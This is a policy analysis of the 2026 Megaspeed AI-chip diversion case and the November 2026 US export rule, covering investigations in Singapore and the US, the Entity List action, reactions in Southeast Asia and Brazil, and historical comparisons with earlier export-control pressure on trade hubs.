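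On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that chips linked to the case had been exported from Malaysia, according to The Star's *No indication AI chips were exported from Malaysia in NVIDIA-Megaspeed case* (2026). His statement is weak evidence because his trade ministry was only then asking customs whether the chips had left.

### Suspects abroad

Singapore's ongoing inquiry into Megaspeed also covers six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since it began. The police can ask to interview them abroad but cannot make them come to Singapore. An extradition request generally requires a charge and enough evidence to support it, and the police still lack evidence that these six people might supply.

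Huang was the exception. Singapore held her passport from 24 June 2025 until 26 February 2026, and she left the day it was returned. Singapore has an extradition arrangement with the United States, so this was Washington's best opportunity to arrest her if it had a case. No US charge became public. Prosecutors sometimes file charges under seal, so one may have existed, but it would have been strange not to use it while she couldn't travel.

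Neither government has said whether Singapore told Washington before it returned the passport. Singapore should have, because it knew of the American inquiry. But it could hardly have kept the passport indefinitely for a foreign case in which no one had requested her arrest. Barring her from returning also had a drawback, because the police are still investigating the company she used to control and can no longer expect to question her in Singapore.

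### Secrecy in Washington

The United States may have good reasons for its silence about Super Micro. Federal prosecutors have their own case against people linked to the company, over US$2.5 billion of servers. Documents sent to Singapore could reach defence lawyers there and might reveal witnesses or warn other suspects.

American law also keeps the proceedings of grand juries secret. These are panels of citizens that hear prosecutors' evidence and decide whether to bring charges. But a judge can allow the government to share grand jury material with a foreign prosecutor for a criminal investigation, and the rule does not stop a company from handing over its own business records. Secrecy could explain a delay or a partial answer. It less easily explains more than a year of "limited information", unless the Justice Department asked Super Micro to withhold it, which nobody has alleged.

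Disorder within the US government may also have contributed. The joint statement says that the Justice Department took the lead after the June check. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary, relays a less flattering version from American press reports, that Commerce paused or diverted the inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025.

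The joint statement promised to correct "inaccurate information" but did not identify which reports were wrong. It also gave no date for the handover or for anything after June 2025. Singapore's dates are consistent with a handover that summer. Singapore raised Super Micro with "the US authorities" in July and with the Justice Department and the FBI from September. A request made while one agency is passing a case to another can easily be missed, but this would not explain why the later reminders achieved so little.

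### Seven firms on the Entity List

BIS first acted publicly on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the check, by restricting exports to seven firms: Megaspeed and two others in Singapore, three that it listed under Malaysia, and Megaspeed's Thai company. One of the seven is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send these firms anything subject to US export rules, including chips, software and spare parts, and BIS will presume that it should refuse applications.

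The rule cites a "significant risk" of the firms "being or becoming involved" in diversion, but it does not state that any diversion occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Listing a company does not require such a finding. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can list a company by majority vote if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the company poses such a risk. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

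The listing is therefore compatible with Singapore's decision in February. Singapore's police had to decide whether they could prove an offence by one person beyond reasonable doubt, while the American committee only had to judge the risk from seven companies. Still, the committee must have had some facts to go on. These may have emerged after February, or come from intelligence that could not be used in court. If American officials already had usable evidence while Singapore was asking for it, they chose not to share it with the police force best placed to act on it.

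BIS could list the firms without help from Singapore or Malaysia, which is much of the Entity List's appeal. But a listing is a poor substitute for a criminal case, because it sends nobody to prison and tells the public nothing about where the servers went. A little more cooperation might also have improved the list, since MITI said within a day that one of the three firms listed under Malaysia was not a Malaysian entity.

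*Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that the investigations in Singapore and the United States both continue. The listing could make them harder. Until November, BIS could persuade Megaspeed to accept a voluntary check by threatening to cut off its supply of chips, but it has now carried out that threat. Megaspeed still has one reason to share its records, because it can ask the committee to remove it from the list. Removal takes a unanimous vote, and the members would presumably want to know where the servers are.

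## Whether pressure changes what hubs do

The Entity List let Washington act against Megaspeed alone, but it did nothing to change how Singapore or Malaysia polices its own trade. BIS wrote the November 2026 rule partly to change that. The United States has pressed third countries over strategic goods since the early Cold War, and those governments have often responded by passing laws. There is much less evidence that the unwanted trade then fell, and the clearest drops followed threats to banks.

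| Case | Threat or offer | Law that followed | Change in trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral states, 1980s | Loss of American technology, or easier licensing for comparable controls | New re-export controls, as in Austria | Unknown |
| Emirates, 2007 | A list of diversion-prone countries | Export control law within about six months | Iran trade fell only years later |
| Malaysia, 2004–2010 | Diplomatic pressure and a UN duty | Strategic Trade Act, after six years | Too small to measure |
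| Turkey, the Emirates and Central Asia, 2022–2024 | Sanctions on companies, then a threat to banks | Transit ban, border tracking and a customs block | Sharp fall in Turkish exports after the threat to banks |

### Neutral states in the Cold War

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland were not members. They bought Western technology and also traded with the East, so they worried US officials much as Malaysia does now. In November 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers intercepted parts of a powerful American computer being shipped to the Soviet Union through South Africa and Sweden.

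Washington threatened to hold back technology from these countries, but it also offered them easier access if they cooperated. Under a 1985 amendment to the US Export Administration Act, if a non-member agreed to export restrictions comparable in practice to CoCom's, the Commerce Department had to treat exports to it like exports to CoCom members. This meant far fewer licences and shorter waits. Austria had already amended its foreign trade law around the end of 1984 so that it could control re-exports of imported technology. By the early 1990s the United States recognised eight cooperating places: Austria, Finland, Ireland, Sweden, Switzerland, New Zealand, South Korea and Hong Kong, then a British colony.

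It is hard to tell whether less equipment reached Moscow as a result, because secret purchases don't appear in trade statistics. One of the most damaging leaks of the decade came from inside CoCom, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers. Both countries already had the kind of law that Washington wanted from Austria. The CoCom agreements are good evidence that a clear offer can lead governments to pass laws, but weak evidence about the effect on trade.

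### The Emirates in 2007

In February 2007 BIS asked for comments on a new category of country, "destinations of diversion concern", for which exporters would need more licences. The draft criteria included heavy transit trade, weak export controls and unwillingness to cooperate with the United States. BIS named no country, but many observers thought the proposal was aimed at the United Arab Emirates, because Iranian buyers got American goods through Dubai.

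About six months later, the Emirates issued Federal Law No. 13 of 2007, which created a general system of import and export controls. BIS never put the new category into force. On timing alone, this is the strongest case that pressure changes what hubs do.

The Emirates had other reasons to act, though. The Security Council had banned sales to Iran that could help its nuclear programme in December 2006, and that ban bound the Emirates regardless of what BIS did. They also wanted a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, which took effect in December 2009. They were slower to apply the law than to pass it, and did not set up the committee that runs the system until 2009.

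Trade between the Emirates and Iran kept growing for several years after the law. Dubai's share of it fell by about a third in 2012. By then, a 2010 US law had threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they dealt with blacklisted Iranian banks, and Iran's currency had collapsed. Most of this trade was in ordinary goods like food and household appliances, so the total is only a rough guide to the smuggling of controlled parts.

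### Malaysia after the Khan network

In October 2003 Western governments diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and found centrifuge parts for Libya's secret nuclear programme. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, had made the parts for the network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology. Malaysian police concluded that the company had not known what the parts were for. Malaysia had no general law on exports of this kind.

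President Bush described the Malaysian factory in a speech in February 2004. Two months later the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have effective export controls. Malaysia's parliament did not pass the Strategic Trade Act until April 2010, about a week before Prime Minister Najib Razak met President Obama at a nuclear summit in Washington. The date of the vote suggests that Najib wanted something to show Obama. But if American pressure produced the Act, it took six years to do so, and Malaysia was also under a UN obligation to act.

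Trade data can't show whether the Act worked, because the Libyan contract, worth about RM13 million, is too small to stand out in the trade figures of a major electronics exporter. The problem did not disappear. In December 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned front companies in Malaysia that it accused of buying parts for Iranian drones. Although nobody could have planned it in 2010, the Act also gave the trade ministry a ready legal basis for the AI chip permit of 2025.

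### Goods for Russia after 2022

The trade data on Russia are much better. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned sales of many electronics and machine parts to it, and some of the goods began to arrive through its neighbours. Bloomberg reported that Kazakhstan's exports of advanced semiconductors to Russia rose from US$12,000 in 2021 to US$3.7 million in 2022.

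*The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), a paper by Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, compares monthly exports by product from the EU, Britain and the United States. Exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, and rose more for sanctioned products than for others, as one would expect if traders were rerouting goods. The extra trade replaced only a small part of what the West had stopped selling to Russia directly.

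Western envoys pressed these governments, and some responded. In March 2023 Turkey stopped sanctioned Western goods from passing through to Russia, and in April Kazakhstan began using an online system to track goods crossing its borders. In June 2023 the EU gave itself the power to restrict exports to a whole country that let goods through, but it did not use that power for more than two years.

Russia found other suppliers. The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, calculated in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) that Russia's imports of "battlefield goods", the types of component found in its weapons, were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. China and Hong Kong supplied most of these goods.

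The pressure had more effect once the US threatened banks. In December 2023 an executive order allowed the US Treasury to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Banks in Turkey, the Emirates and China soon began delaying or refusing Russian payments, and Turkey's exports to Russia in the first quarter of 2024 were about a third lower than a year earlier. Much of the lost trade was harmless, because banks that feared being cut off did not check every invoice for microchips. Although Turkey never joined the sanctions, later in 2024, after American warnings, it changed its customs system to block exports to Russia of several dozen kinds of American-origin goods with military uses.

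Prices also suggest that the controls hurt Russia, even though it could still buy the goods. BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, estimated that Chinese exporters raised their prices for export-controlled goods by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other buyers.

The comparison with Russia has limits for AI chips. Russian weapons use many cheap parts that thousands of firms sell, whereas Nvidia designs most of the chips that the US government wants to control and can itself refuse to sell to a buyer. China became Russia's main supplier, but it is the destination for smuggled AI chips, so smugglers cannot use it as a friendly hub.

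### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Singapore and Malaysia answered the November rule with talks, inspections and advice to companies, while Thailand's officials mostly tried to calm investors. A commerce ministry spokesman said on 18 November that the United States was requiring licences case by case and had not banned chip exports, according to the Thai newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026). The commerce minister, Suphajee Suthumpun, thought the effect might be small because few of Thailand's imported chips come from the United States. The article quotes her putting that share at 0.7% but also reports a preliminary figure of 6–7%.

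Neither figure is very useful. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so counting imports from the United States would miss most of what the rule covers. Suphajee herself warned that import figures could not settle the matter, because the rule also restricts renting computing power.

Reuters' *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026) quotes an assistant governor who expected little harm if Thai businesses could meet the American requirements and explain their investments. Thailand had 42 data centres in February, with about 750 billion baht (US$22.2 billion) of investment. The Board of Investment was also confident, saying the main digital investors were American companies, according to Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Reuters' report that TikTok, which has a Chinese parent,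 had put US$24.61 billion into Thai projects in 2026, more than the value of the whole sector in February.

Santitarn Sathirathai, an assistant minister at Thailand's finance ministry, compared the American requirement to banks' customer checks and said it could push Thailand to put its data-centre business in order. According to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026), he said that Thailand needs to know who owns each centre, whom it serves and what the technology is for, and should be finding this out even without the American requirement. Thailand is more likely to keep such checks in place if it wants them for its own reasons than if it adopts them to please Washington.

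Indonesia was still reviewing the possible effects of the controls on 19 November, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026). Eight days later its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, announced three measures: a common position across ministries, better enforcement against misuse of data centres, and talks with Washington about licences. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) reports that she urged operators to know who their customers are and what they use the computing power for. Knowing the use is a demanding standard because a customer can rent chips for one job and run another. Hafid created no penalty for operators that fail to check.

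Brazil's government said even less at first. On 17 November it was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The government also has a public supercomputer project at stake, worth about R$1 billion, that could need thousands of advanced chips. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) notes that the project may now need American licences, and that BIS identified no Brazilian company or case of diversion in Brazil. The government therefore has no named smuggler to prosecute or particular gap to close.

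The economist Igor Lucena said the rule could be one of the harshest sanctions the United States has ever imposed on Brazil, and he interpreted it as punishment for Brazil's regulation of big technology companies (Galão, 2026, *Batalha da IA coloca Brasil na mira de Trump*). His claim about severity seems exaggerated because BIS is still willing to grant licences, and his claim about motive is a guess.

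### The rule and the scandal

The rule came days after reports about Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, and it is easy to blame one for damage that the other did. The order of events helps to separate them:

| November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7–8 | Press reports about the two Huangs |
| 10–13 | YTL Power loses an eighth of its market value; bankers report that about half of Malaysian data-centre financing deals have stalled |
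| 16 | BIS files the rule |
| 19 | The rule takes effect |
| 24 | Washington announces that it has blacklisted Megaspeed and six other firms |
| By 26 | Reports that Nvidia has stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries |

YTL Power's loss therefore cannot measure investors' reaction to the rule itself. Teoh quotes an analyst who worried about how much of YTL's capacity Megaspeed used, whether the contracts were enforceable and who might replace the tenant. These concerns about one customer would have hurt the shares even if BIS had done nothing.

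The stalled loans are harder to attribute to either the scandal or the rule. They also predate the rule, but the bankers expected delays to last until Washington made its intentions clear. Malaysia was already preparing for new controls that week, so some lenders were probably reacting to a rule they expected. The scandal made that rule more likely and perhaps harsher, so even perfect data could not fully separate their effects.

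After the rule took effect, the reports from Malaysia were pessimistic but vague. Mustaffa quotes a property consultant in Johor who said that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective", and that projects dependent on Chinese customers might struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built.

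That estimate is probably less serious than it sounds. The same person explained that operators had signed up for far more electricity than they yet needed, to lock in the price, and had reserved half of it for Chinese clients. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, nearly 17 times the 1,400 megawatts the industry had in operation. Developers would have abandoned some of that even without the rule. Malaysian companies had asked for guidance and support to deal with the licences, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026).

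Nvidia's decision to stop shipments may do more immediate damage than either the rule or the scandal. Dell, Supermicro and others told customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that Nvidia would not let their server orders ship, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Antara News. Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) dates Nvidia's order to 29 November, but that must be too late, because Antara had covered the halt two days earlier. In early December it was still unclear how long the halt would last.

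A licence requirement would have held up many of these orders anyway. But the rule treats Brazil the same way, and the reports do not mention a halt there, though Nvidia may have few orders from Brazil. If it is still shipping to licensed buyers there while refusing similar buyers in Southeast Asia, that would suggest the scandal, or fear of diversion in that region, caused the refusals. Brazil is the closest available test of the rule alone, because Megaspeed had no reported business there. A careful study would compare orders, loans and share prices in Brazil with those in the four Asian countries. It would also include an unlisted neighbour, such as the Philippines, to capture nervousness about the whole region.

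### Will the hubs tighten?

So far, the evidence that hubs will tighten their controls is mostly statements. Malaysia is considering a law on data-centre disclosure, Singapore has offered to help with American checks, and Thai and Indonesian officials want operators to know their customers. None of the four had passed a new law within three weeks of the rule, but that is too soon to expect one. The Emirates took about six months to pass one in 2007.

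The prediction will look wrong if, by the end of 2027, none of the four requires data centres to disclose their large customers or requires importers to register AI chips. Refused permits, seizures and prosecutions would be better evidence for it than a new statute, which would not be enough on its own, as the Emirates' slow start shows.

### Will the trade move elsewhere?

The Russian case suggests instead that diversion will shift to countries BIS has not listed. Smugglers need a company, a warehouse and a freight agent, which they can find in dozens of countries. C4ADS has already traced shipments to China through India, which is not on the November list.

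Lawful rentals are much less mobile. A Chinese company that moves from a data centre in Johor to one in Manila is still subject to the same worldwide limit on computing power, and a new site can take years to build and connect to the grid. The secretary of commerce can also add countries to the list, but each addition will come after the trade has moved there.

Two figures would help to test whether traders are rerouting chips. If they are, server imports should rise faster than data-centre capacity in some unlisted countries, much as exports to Kyrgyzstan outran any plausible local demand. The black-market price of Nvidia servers in China should also fall back after an initial jump. If the price stays high for a year and imports don't surge in any unlisted country, the pressure will have closed routes rather than moved them.

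### Will buyers turn to Chinese chips?

A Thai industry source told The Nation Thailand that Chinese cloud companies in Thailand may turn to Chinese-developed chips because they will find it harder to expand with American ones. Outside estimates put the total processing performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 12,500. By that measure, an operator could match 2,000 H100s with about 2,530 910Cs, but it would need nearly three to match each B200. Its engineers would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

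Supply is a bigger obstacle. Chinese companies have been renting Nvidia chips in Johor, which suggests that they could not get enough good ones at home. Every Ascend chip Huawei sends to Thailand is also one fewer for a data centre in China. In the short run, this outcome would therefore do little to increase China's total computing power, which is Washington's stated concern. Over a longer period, it could deprive Nvidia of its customers in the region and Washington of its main means of pressure.

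Large Ascend orders from data centres in the five countries would support the prediction. It will look wrong if, by the end of 2027, operators there have instead waited for American licences, brought in American partners or cancelled their projects.

These outcomes can happen together. The most likely combination is that Malaysia and Thailand require more disclosure, smugglers try new routes, and American cloud companies take some of the business that local operators lose. A broad move to Chinese chips seems the least likely outcome in the next year or two, because it depends on factories that China has not yet built.

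### What cooperation buys

A government deciding whether to cooperate compares the cost with the punishment it expects to avoid. In a simple model, cooperation is worthwhile if:

(pₙ − p꜀) × L > C

Here pₙ is the chance that Washington lists a country that does not cooperate, p꜀ is the chance that it lists one that does, L is the loss from being listed and C is the cost of cooperating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that listing would cost a country US$1 billion and proper enforcement US$100 million. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of listing by more than ten percentage points. Washington can raise L by adding tariffs or stricter licences, but this will not make cooperation worthwhile if cooperating and uncooperative countries face the same chance of being listed.

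CoCom's partners could see a wide gap between the two chances because an American statute specified what they would get for adopting comparable controls. The Emirates also saw a gap, since they passed a law and were never listed. But in November 2026 BIS listed Malaysia even though it had a chip permit with American thresholds. The timing was even more awkward for Thailand. Posttoday reports that on 17 November, the day after BIS filed the rule, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul signed a joint statement with President Trump confirming that they had settled the substance of a trade agreement.

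The model leaves out some rewards that Washington can still offer, such as approving licences quickly, taking a country off the list or sparing it the harsher measures threatened in the rule. According to Antara News, Jacob Helberg of the State Department said at his briefing on 1 December that he looked forward to working with Singapore, Indonesia and others on secure exports, and that only trusted partners would keep their access. Governments also have their own reasons to watch data centres, as Santitarn argued.

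But ministers in Kuala Lumpur and Bangkok will have trouble defending costly enforcement at home with a promise of future trust. They could make a better case if BIS, in its first licence decisions, approves locally owned buyers sooner in countries that check where chips go and who uses them. Other governments would then have a reason to copy those checks. Ministers will have little to show for the expense if BIS treats all five countries alike.
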